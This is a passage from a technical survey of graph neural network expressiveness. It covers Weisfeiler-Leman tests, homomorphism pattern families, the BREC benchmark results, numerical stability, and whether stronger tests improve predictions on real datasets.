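If a test with a pattern family does not separate $G$ from $H$, it also does not separate $G\times K$ from $H\times K$ for any graph $K$. So if the combination has the same value on any two graphs the test does not separate, its values on $G$ and $H$ remain equal after each term is multiplied by $\hom(F,K)$, for every $K$. With enough choices of $K$, the resulting equations force each term to be the same for $G$ and $H$.

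For cycles and paths, the condition gives these limits:

| What the test counts | 1-WL | SWL(VS) | SSWL, SLFWL(2), 2-FWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| cycles in the whole graph | none | up to length 7 | up to length 7 |
| cycles through a given node | none | up to length 4 | up to length 7 |
| paths in the whole graph | up to 3 nodes | up to 7 nodes | up to 7 nodes |
| paths from a given end node | up to 3 nodes | up to 4 nodes | up to 7 nodes |

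Plain node marking already reaches the limits of 3-WL over the whole graph. Every image of a 7-cycle has treewidth at most 2 and at most seven edges. The only connected pattern with these properties outside the family of node marking is two triangles joined by an edge. A closed walk that covers this pattern must cross the joining edge twice, which takes at least eight steps, so the pattern is not an image of the 7-cycle.

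Counts at a single node are much harder for node marking. The colour of a node $w$ summarises only the copy in which $w$ carries the mark, so deleting $w$ itself must leave a forest. Merging the two neighbours of $w$ in a 5-cycle gives a triangle with $w$ attached by an edge, and deleting $w$ leaves the triangle. Node marking can therefore determine the number of 5-cycles in a graph but not how many pass through each node. The difference matters for predictions about single atoms or people.

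The stronger tests hardly differ in which small patterns they can count. Of the 112 connected patterns with six nodes, 1-WL determines the number of copies for only one, the star, while each of the other four tests does so for 24. SSWL also matches 2-FWL on counts at nodes and edges for all patterns with up to six nodes or eight edges. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* raises the question of whether SSWL, which needs much less computation than 2-FWL, is any less useful in practice.

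### The families of spectral tests

Gai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*, found the family of the spectral test, whose projection entries are equivalent to the walk counts $W_k(u,v)$. Take a tree and replace each edge by a bundle of one or more paths with the same two ends. Gai and colleagues call the result a parallel tree. The test counts it with the recursion for ordinary trees, except that a branch may now lead to any node of the graph:

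$$\hom(F,u)=\prod_i\ \sum_{v\in V}\Big(\prod_{k\in L_i}W_k(u,v)\Big)\hom(F_i,v),$$

where $L_i$ lists the path lengths in the bundle leading to branch $F_i$. Each round adds one level, so after $d$ rounds the family consists of exactly the parallel trees of depth at most $d$.

After one round, the bundles all start at the same node, and deleting it leaves a forest. The one-round test is therefore at most as strong as node marking, and Gai and colleagues prove that it is strictly weaker. From the second round on, the two are incomparable. Two triangles joined by an edge form a parallel tree of depth two, which node marking cannot count. Node marking can count a pentagon cut into three triangles by two diagonals from one corner, because deleting that corner leaves a path. This pattern is not a parallel tree. No single node's deletion disconnects it, so it would have to be a single bundle, but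 a bundle has at most two nodes with more than two neighbours and this pattern has three. The spectral test is strictly weaker than SSWL for any number of rounds.

Every additional round adds patterns to the family, because a long chain of bundles is a parallel tree of large depth. This disproves a conjecture by Arvind and colleagues that the test stops gaining power after a constant number of rounds. For counting cycles, though, one round is enough up to length 6, and two rounds are enough up to length 7. The 7-cycle needs the second round because one of its images, a triangle with an extra edge attached to each of two corners, has depth two.

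The eigenvalues alone determine much less. Gai and colleagues prove that the family of graphs whose homomorphism counts the eigenvalues determine consists of the cycles, the single node and the single edge. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a 4-cycle with an isolated node, namely 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. But a path of three nodes has 20 homomorphisms into the first graph and 16 into the second, and 1-WL separates the two graphs by their degrees.

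### Logic with counting

A second exact description uses logic, where a formula distinguishes two graphs if it is true of only one. The formulas can state that at least $i$ nodes have a property, and they can use only a fixed number of variables, which they may reuse. "Some node $x$ has at least three neighbours $y$" needs two variables and is true of the four-node star but not the four-node path. "Some $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all adjacent" needs three. *Symmetric Algebraic Circuits and Homomorphism Polynomials* (2025) restates the theorem that formulas with $k$ variables distinguish the same pairs of graphs as homomorphism counts of patterns with treewidth below $k$. Two variables therefore correspond to 1-WL and three to 2-FWL.

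Limiting how deeply a formula's quantifiers are nested also corresponds to limiting the patterns' treedepth, a stricter measure than treewidth. *Going deep and going wide* (2025) proves that the resulting families are maximal, with and without a limit on the number of variables. For the tests in between, *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* only points to a relation with guarded logic, where a quantifier ranges over neighbours instead of all nodes.

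A person can often see why two graphs differ by reading a formula that distinguishes them, but often not by comparing two unequal homomorphism counts. Neither description makes it obvious what else a test determines. Dorfman and colleagues show that, if the colours include edge capacities, lengths and costs, 1-WL determines the maximum flow between two marked nodes and the shortest path between them within a cost budget. 2-FWL determines the best spanning tree within a budget. None of these is the count of a single pattern, although some of the proofs use homomorphism counts.

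### Distances between graphs

Pattern families and logic treat every difference alike. If one edge is removed from a graph with 10,000 nodes, 1-WL separates the two versions at once, although a network may give them almost the same output. Böker, Levie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance. They work with homomorphism densities, which divide the count by the number of all maps from the pattern's nodes to the graph's nodes. Their main theorem says that the following kinds of closeness imply one another:

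- The colours of 1-WL have similar distributions, where similar colours count as close.
- The densities of all trees up to some size are close.
- All message-passing networks with a given number of layers, and a given limit on how sharply their outputs can change, produce similar outputs.

A fourth kind uses a "tree distance" that Böker defined earlier. Graphs that are close enough in one sense are also close in another, and how close they must be does not depend on their size.

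The theorem covers only the power of 1-WL on graphs without node features, so the hexagon and the two triangles, which 1-WL cannot separate, are at distance zero. Some graphs that 1-WL does separate are also at distance zero, because densities do not depend on a graph's size. For example, the triangle and the octahedron have the same densities for all patterns, because replacing each corner of the triangle with two non-adjacent nodes gives the octahedron.

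Sparse graphs are a bigger problem. In the example with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges, the density of an edge is 0.0004, and larger trees have even smaller densities unless the graph has nodes of very high degree. All large graphs of low degree are therefore close to one another and to the graph with no edges. The distance works best for dense graphs, but most molecules, road maps and citation networks are sparse.

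### Counting separated pairs

The simplest measure of a test's power is the number of graph pairs it separates in some collection. This measure requires no theory, works even for tests without a pattern family, and can be applied directly to the graphs of interest. But the score depends on the collection. SWL(VS), SSWL, SLFWL(2) and 2-FWL each separate all 45 pairs of skip-link rings with 41 nodes and none of the 105 pairs of strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes. The four tests therefore score the same on each collection, although each test's pattern family contains infinitely many patterns that the previous one lacks.

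## Do trained networks separate the pairs that their tests separate?

A theorem that a network is as strong as a test shows that the network can separate only the pairs of graphs that the test separates, whatever its weights, and that some weights separate all of them. The second part holds only under certain conditions. For a network on pairs of edges, Yang requires a fixed number of rounds, a limit on the number of edges and a finite list of possible edge features. The theorem does not show that training finds such weights, and it does not account for rounding errors. Only an experiment can show which pairs a trained network separates, and these pairs make up its realised expressiveness.

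### Three older test sets

Until 2023, most such experiments used three sets of graphs. EXP has 1,200 graphs, each made of a core and a planar part that only adds noise, but the cores form only three essentially different pairs. CSL has fifteen renumbered copies of each of the ten skip-link rings with 41 nodes, and the network has to classify each copy by its ring. SR25 consists of the 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes.

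The graphs in each dataset come from a single construction, so they are about equally hard to separate. Most recent networks beyond 1-WL score close to 100 per cent on EXP and CSL. On SR25, a network no more powerful than 3-WL gives all 15 graphs the same output, so it classifies only one in fifteen correctly. A network therefore tends to score either near 100 per cent or at chance, and networks of different strength between 1-WL and 3-WL usually get the same score.

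### The 400 pairs of BREC

*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, by Wang and Zhang, introduced a larger benchmark called BREC. It has 400 pairs of graphs without node features, and 1-WL separates none of them.

| Category | Pairs | Graphs | Pairs that 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | irregular graphs with 10 nodes | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | regular graphs with 6 to 10 nodes | 50 |
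| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 16 to 35 nodes | 0 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | a special kind of strongly regular graph | 0 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | equal parameters within each pair | 0 |
| Extension | 100 | mostly 10-node graphs that defeat other extensions of 1-WL | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | built from base graphs with 3 to 7 nodes | 60 |

The Basic pairs come from a search through all 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes, in which 83,074 graphs shared their 1-WL result with another graph. Most Extension pairs come from the same search. For example, 1,132 of the 83,074 graphs still share their result with another graph when every node also carries counts of the connected induced patterns with up to four nodes.

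The 4-vertex condition requires that the number of edges among the common neighbours of two nodes depend only on whether they are adjacent. The rook's graph meets this condition, but the Shrikhande graph does not. The CFI pairs use the construction of Cai, Fürer and Immerman and have up to 198 nodes. 4-WL separates 20 of the 40 CFI pairs that 3-WL fails to separate.

For each pair, a new network starts from random weights and trains on those two graphs alone, usually for about 20 epochs. If $f(G)$ and $f(H)$ are its outputs, training reduces the loss

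$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\|f(G)\|\,\|f(H)\|}\Big),$$

which is zero once the two vectors are at a right angle or further apart. The network never has to handle a graph it has not seen, so a BREC score measures separation and not generalisation. Training hundreds of networks is also slow. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) reports results for only the first 260 pairs, because highly symmetric graphs made the full set too expensive.

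### Real differences and rounding errors

Renumbering a graph's vertices changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and this changes the rounding. In double precision, for example, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the last digit. A network therefore gives slightly different outputs for two numberings of the same graph, and a benchmark must not count this as a separation.

A fixed threshold does not solve the problem. Wang and Zhang tried one on PPGN, Maron and colleagues' network, which has the power of 3-WL. With a threshold of 0.0001, PPGN appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, but it also appeared to separate a graph from a renumbered copy of itself in 189 cases. Raising the threshold to 0.1 still left 107 such errors.

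BREC uses a statistical test instead. It makes 32 renumbered copies of each graph, and the network turns each copy into a vector of 16 numbers. Let $d_i=f(G_i)-f(H_i)$ be the difference for the $i$-th copies, $\bar d$ the mean of these differences and $S$ their covariance matrix. The benchmark computes Hotelling's statistic

$$T^2=32\,\bar d^{\top}S^{-1}\bar d ,$$

which is large when the mean difference is large compared with the scatter. A second calculation compares $G$ with renumbered copies of itself. The network gets credit for the pair only if the first value is above 72.34 and the second is below it.

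If the noise were normally distributed, a pair with no real difference would exceed this threshold one time in twenty, giving about 20 false successes in 400 pairs. The actual rate seems much lower. Marey and Laclau (2026), in *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks*, ran three ordinary message-passing networks through the official procedure, and each scored exactly 0.

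### Networks compared with their own tests

Wang and Zhang measured 16 networks and reported the best of ten runs for each. For each network, they also ran the test that describes its power, which uses exact colours instead of vectors. The table shows a selection of their results and adds Marey and Laclau's scores for GIN and GCN, two plain message-passing networks. All the others separate at least 58 of the 60 Basic pairs, except Graphormer, which separates 16.

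| Network | What it adds to 1-WL | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | All (400) | Its test (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, GCN | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphormer | shortest-path distances | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 | 83 |
| KP-GNN | shells at each distance and the edges in them | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 | 291 |
| GSN | counts of patterns with up to four nodes | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 | 254 |
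| NGNN | ego-nets without marks | 48 | 59 | 0 | 166 | 167 |
| DS-GNN | separate copies, one per node | 48 | 100 | 16 | 222 | 243 |
| DSS-GNN | copies that exchange information | 48 | 100 | 15 | 221 | 232 |
| SSWL_P | the SSWL update | 50 | 100 | 38 | 248 | 262 |
| I²-GNN | a mark on a node and on one neighbour | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 | 301 |
| δ-k-LGNN | colours on pairs, local updates | 50 | 100 | 6 | 216 | 267 |
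| PPGN | the 2-FWL update | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 | 270 |

Most of these networks separate at most about 20 fewer pairs than their tests do. The shortfall is larger for PPGN (37 pairs) and δ-k-LGNN (51 pairs), and is entirely in the CFI category. In the other categories, which have smaller graphs, both networks separate every pair that 3-WL separates.

Networks with stronger tests do not always separate more pairs. PPGN has a stronger test than SSWL_P but separates 15 fewer pairs. DSS-GNN can do everything that DS-GNN can but separates one fewer. Networks with similar totals can also separate different kinds of pairs. The totals for GSN and SSWL_P differ by only six, but GSN separates 49 regular pairs that 3-WL misses and no CFI pairs, while SSWL_P separates 38 CFI pairs and none of the regular pairs that 3-WL misses.

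The last column gives 243 for DS-GNN's test and 232 for DSS-GNN's, although the second test uses all the information that the first one uses, so the two runs must have differed in their marks or their number of rounds. The study also lists 251 as the limit for DropGNN, which deletes nodes at random. DropGNN scored 177 with 100 random samples per graph and 260 with 1,200, so 251 is not an upper bound. For SSWL_P, one table gives 258 instead of 248, but only 248 agrees with the counts by category.

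### The best scores since then

The highest score in the original study was 281, by I²-GNN. By 2024 PPGN had reached 305 with homomorphism counts, according to *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026). That result comes from *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks*, which attributes it to patterns that contain a 4-clique. These patterns let PPGN separate more than twice as many regular pairs as before.

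The networks in the next table date from 2025 and 2026 and separate every Basic and Extension pair.

| Network | Regular (140) | CFI (100) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT | 50 | 24 | 234 |
| FloydNet | 50 | 60 | 270 |
| AG-GIN | 87 | 33 | 280 |
| FloydNet with KP-GNN's features | 106 | 60 | 326 |
| ILG-3-GNN, untrained | 139 | 60 | 359 |
| 3-FloydNet | 140 | 80 | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | 140 | 99 | 399 |

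PPGT is the transformer from *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners*. AG-GIN, from *CLEARMIND* (2026), gives GIN extra features based on a kind of electrical resistance. It separates 37 more of the regular pairs than 3-WL does. If this score is right, AG-GIN's features must contain more than the ordinary resistances between nodes, because 2-FWL already determines those.

*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the vector for $(u,v)$, it takes a weighted average over all intermediate nodes $w$, where each term combines the vectors of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$. Neither FloydNet nor PPGN can separate a pair that 3-WL cannot, but FloydNet separates all 270 pairs that 3-WL separates, while PPGN misses some of them.

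The larger versions work on triples and quadruples of nodes. They also separate the same pairs as their tests, and 4-FloydNet separates all but one pair in the benchmark. These versions take a lot of memory and time. A graph with 198 nodes has about 1.5 billion ordered quadruples, and updating each one means going through 198 intermediate nodes.

The other way to score above 270 is to add information that 3-WL lacks. KP-GNN does well on regular pairs and FloydNet on CFI pairs, so giving FloydNet the features that KP-GNN precomputes raises FloydNet's score to 326, while the network still works only with pairs of nodes. ILG-3-GNN, Yang's network on the line graph, misses 41 pairs: the 40 CFI pairs that 3-WL cannot separate and one distance-regular pair.

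### Too few layers

A network usually fails to separate a pair if it has fewer layers than the number of rounds its test needs. On BREC, Wang and Zhang found that 3-WL separates 193 pairs after one round, 209 after two, 217 after three, 264 after four and all 270 after five. Most of the pairs separated in later rounds are CFI pairs, whose twist takes several rounds to detect.

Marey and Laclau tested a smaller PPGN with two layers instead of five, and it separated 207 pairs, none of them CFI. 3-WL separates 209 in two rounds, so having too few layers probably explains most of the difference from the published 233.

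They do not explain why the five-layer version falls short of 270. Wang and Zhang suggest that deep networks make outputs too similar, and they found that adding layers did not always help. Rounding may also matter. PPGN's outputs for two copies of the same graph differed by more than 0.1 in 107 cases, perhaps because repeated matrix multiplication produces very large numbers. FloydNet's result rules out the use of vertex pairs as the cause.

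Good input features reduce the number of layers a network needs. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a network given resistances or a related distance as input needs only one layer to separate most of the BREC pairs that stronger tests can separate but 1-WL cannot.

### Two trees and a vanishing margin

Sometimes a network separates two graphs in theory, but the difference between its outputs is too small for a computer to represent. Davidson and Dym (2024) study this in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, using trees whose leaves have nearly balanced features. The following example uses the same idea.

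Two seven-node trees each have a root with two children and two leaves below each child. The root and the children have feature 0 in both trees. In the first tree, one child's leaves both have feature 0 and the other child's leaves have features $-5\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$. In the second tree, one child's leaves have features $-3\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ and the other child's leaves have features $-4\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$. The leaf features differ between the trees for any $\varepsilon>0$, so 1-WL separates the trees before its first round.

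Now run a message-passing network with a smooth activation function. Let the two children have leaves $\pm t_1\varepsilon$ and $\pm t_2\varepsilon$. Swapping a child's two leaves does not change the output, so only even powers of $t_1\varepsilon$ and $t_2\varepsilon$ can appear in its expansion. Swapping the two children does not change it either, so both squares have the same coefficient $C$:

$$\text{output}=F_0+C\,(t_1^2+t_2^2)\,\varepsilon^2+\text{terms of order }\varepsilon^4 .$$

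But $0^2+5^2=3^2+4^2$, so the $\varepsilon^2$ terms are equal in the two trees. Whatever the weights are, the outputs differ by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^4$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

For actual numbers, let a node's new value be the sum of $\sigma(x-1)$ over the values $x$ of its neighbours, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. After two rounds, the two roots differ as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | Leaves of the first tree | Leaves of the second tree | Difference between the roots |
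|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0, ±0.5 | ±0.3, ±0.4 | $7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.01 | 0, 0, ±0.05 | ±0.03, ±0.04 | $7\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.001 | 0, 0, ±0.005 | ±0.003, ±0.004 | $7\times10^{-13}$ |

Both roots have values of about 0.9. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where neighbouring numbers of this size are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart. In the second row the roots differ by about an eighth of that gap, so the difference is lost to rounding, although the features differ in the second decimal place.

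In the worst case, adding layers brings a network's outputs for two different graphs closer together. Davidson and Dym compare the distance between two graphs, $\delta$, with the typical distance between their outputs under random weights. They prove that with smooth activations and $K$ layers, some pairs of graphs have outputs no further apart than about $\delta^{2^{K+1}}$, which is $\delta^{16}$ for three layers.

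They then trained networks to tell such trees apart. GIN, GCN and three other message-passing networks got 50 per cent right, the same as guessing between two classes, while two networks of their own design got 100 per cent. One of these, SortMPNN, sorts the neighbours' values before combining them with different weights, so opposite changes no longer cancel. They prove that its typical output distance shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$.

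This result depends on features that can be arbitrarily close together. BREC's graphs have no features, so the difference on a given pair with given weights is a fixed number, though it may be very small. The theorem shows how a network can lose a separation, but it does not prove that this is why PPGN loses its 37 CFI pairs.

### Width and activation functions

The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, behaves differently. Suppose one node has neighbours with the values $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and another has neighbours with $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. A unit that sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ over the neighbours' values $x$ gives the same total for both nodes if $b$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, because all terms are zero, or if $b$ is at most $-2\varepsilon$, because ReLU then changes nothing and the values cancel. The totals differ only if $b$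 is between these limits, by up to $\varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $b$ is random between −1 and 1, a single unit's output differs across the pair with a probability of 2 per cent. The chance that at least one output differs is 28 per cent with 16 independent units and 92 per cent with 128. A sigmoid unit's output almost always differs, but the difference is much smaller, about $3\times10^{-5}$ when $b=1$.

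A narrow ReLU network can therefore fail where a wide one succeeds. Davidson and Dym give two graphs that 1-WL separates in two rounds but no two-layer, width-one ReLU network of their type can separate. ReLU is often the better choice for wide networks. Its worst case also gets worse with depth, but they prove an exponent of only $1+(K+1)/2$ for it, which is 3 for three layers.

### Sums, averages and maxima

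Averages and maxima can give the same result for different multisets that sums would distinguish. FloydNet uses a weighted average, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, it is not guaranteed to reach the power of 2-FWL. But this weakness cannot explain a failure on BREC, because FloydNet averages over all nodes, and two graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish have the same number of nodes. Two different multisets of the same size contain their members in different proportions, and a suitable weighted average can detect this difference. Averaging over neighbours is riskier because nodes differ in their number of neighbours.

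The final pooling step can also lose or add power. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* separates 56 of the first 260 BREC pairs by changing only this step. A message-passing network ends with the same multiset of node vectors for both graphs of a pair, so the new step has to use information about the graph that the multiset does not contain.

### What training adds

To find out how much of a score comes from training, Wang and Zhang also tested the networks with random weights:

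| Network | Random weights | After training | Its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSN | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| NGNN | 166 | 166 | 167 |
| I²-GNN | 267 | 281 | 301 |
| KP-GNN | 253 | 275 | 291 |
| PPGN | 212 | 233 | 270 |
| DSS-GNN | 142 | 221 | 232 |
| DS-GNN | 80 | 222 | 243 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 58 | 216 | 267 |

With random weights, the first five networks separate at least nine tenths of the pairs they separate after training. The last three depend much more on training.

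Without training, ILG-3-GNN agreed with its test on all 400 BREC pairs and all 105 pairs from SR25, using random weights, width 32 and five layers. Instead of using BREC's statistical test, Yang ran the network on each graph in its stored order and in three random orders. A pair counted as separated only if the smallest distance between outputs for different graphs exceeded the largest distance between outputs for the same graph by a fixed tolerance.

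One theoretical explanation for why this works is that ILG-3-GNN uses sines as activation functions. The difference between its outputs for two graphs is therefore an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero for all weights or non-zero for almost all of them. So if any weights separate a pair, random weights separate it with probability one, apart from rounding errors. This argument fails for ReLU, because a whole range of weights can give exactly equal outputs, as in the example with $b$.

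For smooth networks, then, training on a BREC pair mainly enlarges an existing difference until it exceeds the rounding error. Wang and Zhang list this as one benefit of training, along with searching for weights that realise the network's full power. Either effect could explain DS-GNN's jump from 80 to 222 pairs, since the scores alone do not show whether the untrained outputs were equal or only very close.

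*Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) runs its BREC experiments with untrained, random parameters and checks each graph under three renumberings. Marey and Laclau compared a trained network with its input features, which record the length of the shortest cycle through each edge and the number of such cycles. The network separated 194 pairs, and adding up a fixed random vector for each edge's features separated 193. However, the choice of network made a substantial difference on a molecular prediction task.

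## Does a stronger test give better predictions on real data?

1-WL cannot distinguish any of the 400 pairs of graphs in BREC, but the datasets that researchers use to compare networks contain very few such pairs. In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) ran 1-WL on eleven standard collections of molecules, proteins and social networks. After three rounds, it separated all non-isomorphic graphs in ten of them. In the eleventh, a set of 188 molecules called MUTAG, it identified 96 per cent of the graphs.

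### The accuracy ceiling

A network with the power of 1-WL gives the same answer for all graphs with equal colour counts, so the best it can do is predict the most common class in each such group. If a group has two graphs of one class and one of another, the network gets at most two of the three right. Adding up these maximums over a dataset gives a ceiling on accuracy. Zopf's ceilings after three rounds are about 98 per cent or higher for nine of the eleven datasets. Removing the node labels lowers them by at most 3.2 points.

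The exceptions are IMDB-B and IMDB-M, two sets of graphs about film actors, with ceilings of 88.6 and 63.3 per cent. A stronger test would not raise these ceilings. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, found that only 387 of the 1,500 graphs in IMDB-M are different, and that some identical graphs have different class labels. They also found that a perfect isomorphism test has the same ceiling as 1-WL on all nine benchmarks for which they computed it.

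Trained networks stay far below these ceilings. The next table sets Zopf's figures beside the test accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for GIN, which can match 1-WL, for their own NC-GNN, and for PPGN, which has the power of 3-WL:

| Dataset | Graphs | Ceiling for 1-WL (%) | GIN (%) | NC-GNN (%) | PPGN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 99.7 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 98.0 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
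| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 88.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 73.0 |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 50.5 |

The differences between the networks are smaller than the variation between test runs on every dataset except COLLAB. Zopf concludes that when a more powerful network does better on such data, factors other than its power probably explain why.

However, a high ceiling is weak evidence that a model will predict well on new graphs. On DD, a set of 1,178 proteins, counting the node labels and ignoring all edges already gives a ceiling of 100 per cent, because hardly any two proteins have the same counts. Any description that differs for every graph reaches 100 per cent, even if it does not help predict the class of a new graph. The ceilings show that GIN's errors on these datasets do not come from graphs it cannot separate, but they do not show whether a stronger test gives features that are easier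 to learn from.

For predictions about single nodes, it matters how many nodes 1-WL can tell apart. In *Scaling Weisfeiler-Leman Expressiveness Analysis to Massive Graphs with GPUs*, Biondi, Tribastone and Tschaikowski (2026) counted the final colours on eleven large graphs without using node features. The number of colours is 91 per cent of the number of nodes for a graph from Flickr and 93 per cent for one from Reddit, but only 26 to 40 per cent for four web graphs. The low figures are not necessarily failures of 1-WL, because no test can separate interchangeable nodes, such as two people whose only friend is the same third person. Biondi and colleagues did not check how many of the same-coloured nodes are interchangeable.

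They also found that rounding can merge distinct colours at this scale. An earlier method that computes 1-WL colours with floating-point numbers merged more than 800,000 of the 12.4 million colours in one web graph.

### Where the gains of NC-GNN come from

Liu and colleagues report their largest gain on CLUSTER, a set of 12,000 random graphs with about 117 nodes each. Each graph has several communities, and the network has to assign each node to its community. With 16 layers and about half a million weights, GIN gets an average of 64.7 per cent of the nodes right over four runs, and NC-GNN gets 76.7 per cent.

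NC-GNN's advantage over GIN more likely comes from its use of the edges among a node's neighbours than from its separating power. Members of the same community tend to be connected to one another, so these edges are direct evidence of a community, which GIN would have to infer from degrees. The nodes have about 37 neighbours on average, and 1-WL almost certainly gives every node of such a random graph its own colour, so a stronger test can hardly separate more of them.

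PPGN's results on CLUSTER fit this explanation. Its test is stronger than NC-GNN's, but it reached only 57.1 per cent, below GIN. Its accuracy varied by about seven points between runs, and with eight layers its training diverged. Depth also matters for NC-GNN, which scores 69.8 per cent with four layers and the same number of weights.

An experiment on ogbg-ppa, a set of 158,100 graphs of associations between proteins, comes closer to isolating the cause. GIN scores 68.9 per cent, and NC-GNN scores 71.9 per cent with slightly fewer weights. Giving GIN the number of triangles at each node as an extra input raises its score to 70.6 per cent, which is more than half of the gain. The rest could come from the way NC-GNN combines the features of two adjacent neighbours, which a triangle count doesn't include.

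### Subgraph networks on molecules

Zhang and colleagues report that networks based on SSWL, the strongest test in their classification of node-marking methods, significantly outperform earlier architectures on several benchmarks while using fewer weights. One of these benchmarks is ZINC, the molecular dataset that Barceló and colleagues used to test ring counts.

The cycles SSWL can count explain its gain on molecules better than the graph pairs it can separate. The Fürer pairs that prove it strictly stronger than other marking tests cannot explain the gain. SSWL counts the cycles through each atom up to length seven, while plain node marking counts them only up to length four. Most rings in organic molecules have five or six atoms, and the ZINC target is a solubility score that penalizes rings of more than six. A fair check would be to give the weaker network the ring counts as inputs,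 as Liu and colleagues did with triangles, and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Well-tuned baselines

Some reported gains shrink or disappear when researchers tune the older networks as carefully as the new ones. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retuned three message-passing networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) for classifying nodes and compared them with graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other and are in theory more powerful. The retuned networks matched or beat recent transformers on 17 of 18 datasets.

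In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) then did the same on 14 datasets that each contain many graphs. They added up to six common techniques, such as normalisation, dropout and connections that skip a layer, to GCN, GIN and a third network, GatedGCN. At least one of these networks was among the top three on every dataset, and they came first on eight. On CLUSTER, the top three all scored at least 78.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 for NC-GNN. On ZINC, the top three all had an average error of 0.066 or less, far below the 0.31 that Barceló and colleagues reached with counts of 6-cycles.

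One of the six techniques, random-walk encodings, goes beyond 1-WL, so these results do not show that the power of 1-WL is enough. The encodings give each node the probability that a random walk starting there is back after one step, two steps and so on. A walk from a corner of a triangle is back after three steps with probability 1/4, while a walk on a hexagon cannot be back after three steps, so a network with these inputs separates the hexagon from the two triangles. The comparison also favours the classic networks somewhat, since Luo and colleagues tuned those themselves but took the competitors' scores from the original papers. Still, much of the advantage credited to newer designs came from ordinary training choices, and random-walk encodings, which take little compute, may account for a good part of the rest.

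### Does more power make overfitting worse?

Learning theory gives one reason to expect worse predictions from a stronger test. The VC dimension of a set of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of answers. The larger it is relative to the number of training examples, the weaker the guarantee that a classifier with few training errors will also do well on new data.

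If a test bounds a network's power to distinguish graphs, the network gives the same output for all graphs in a group that the test cannot separate. Its VC dimension is therefore at most the number of such groups, and with ideal weights it reaches that number. In 2023 Morris and colleagues proved a tight connection of this kind between 1-WL and message-passing networks for graphs up to a fixed size.

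For connected graphs with eight nodes, the choice of test changes the guarantee very little. The VC dimension is 11,117 with 3-WL, which separates all the graphs, and at least 10,805 with 1-WL, which fails to separate 312 pairs. The two figures differ by less than three per cent, and both are useless unless the training set is much larger than the number of such graphs that exist. The guarantee is this weak because it has to cover every way of assigning classes to graphs, including random ones.

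Margins give a more useful account of prediction accuracy. We can represent each graph by a vector that counts how often each colour occurs in each round, scaled to length one. A linear classifier divides these vectors with a flat boundary, and the margin $\gamma$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest vector. The guarantee on prediction error depends on how $1/\gamma^2$ compares with the number of training examples, regardless of how many graphs the test can separate.

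*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) uses this theory to study when more power improves generalisation. For every size from six nodes up, it gives a pair of regular graphs that 1-WL cannot separate, but whose vectors become orthogonal when the nodes are labelled with counts of a suitable cycle. It also constructs four graphs that 1-WL can separate and that pattern counts make linearly separable.

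Four graphs give a simple example of this. In one class, the first graph consists of two triangles (six nodes) and the second of three (nine nodes). The other class contains a ring of seven nodes and a ring of eight. 1-WL separates all four because their sizes differ. But every node has two neighbours, so all nodes have the same colour in each round, and the four scaled vectors are identical. Leaving out the scaling does not help, because no cut-off on size puts 6 and 9 on one side and 7 and 8 on the other. If the nodes' starting colours are their triangle counts, the two classes have no colours in common. All graphs in a class then have the same scaled vector, the two classes' vectors are at right angles, and the margin is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. The extra power helps even though 1-WL already separates every graph, as 1-WL also does in most of Zopf's datasets.

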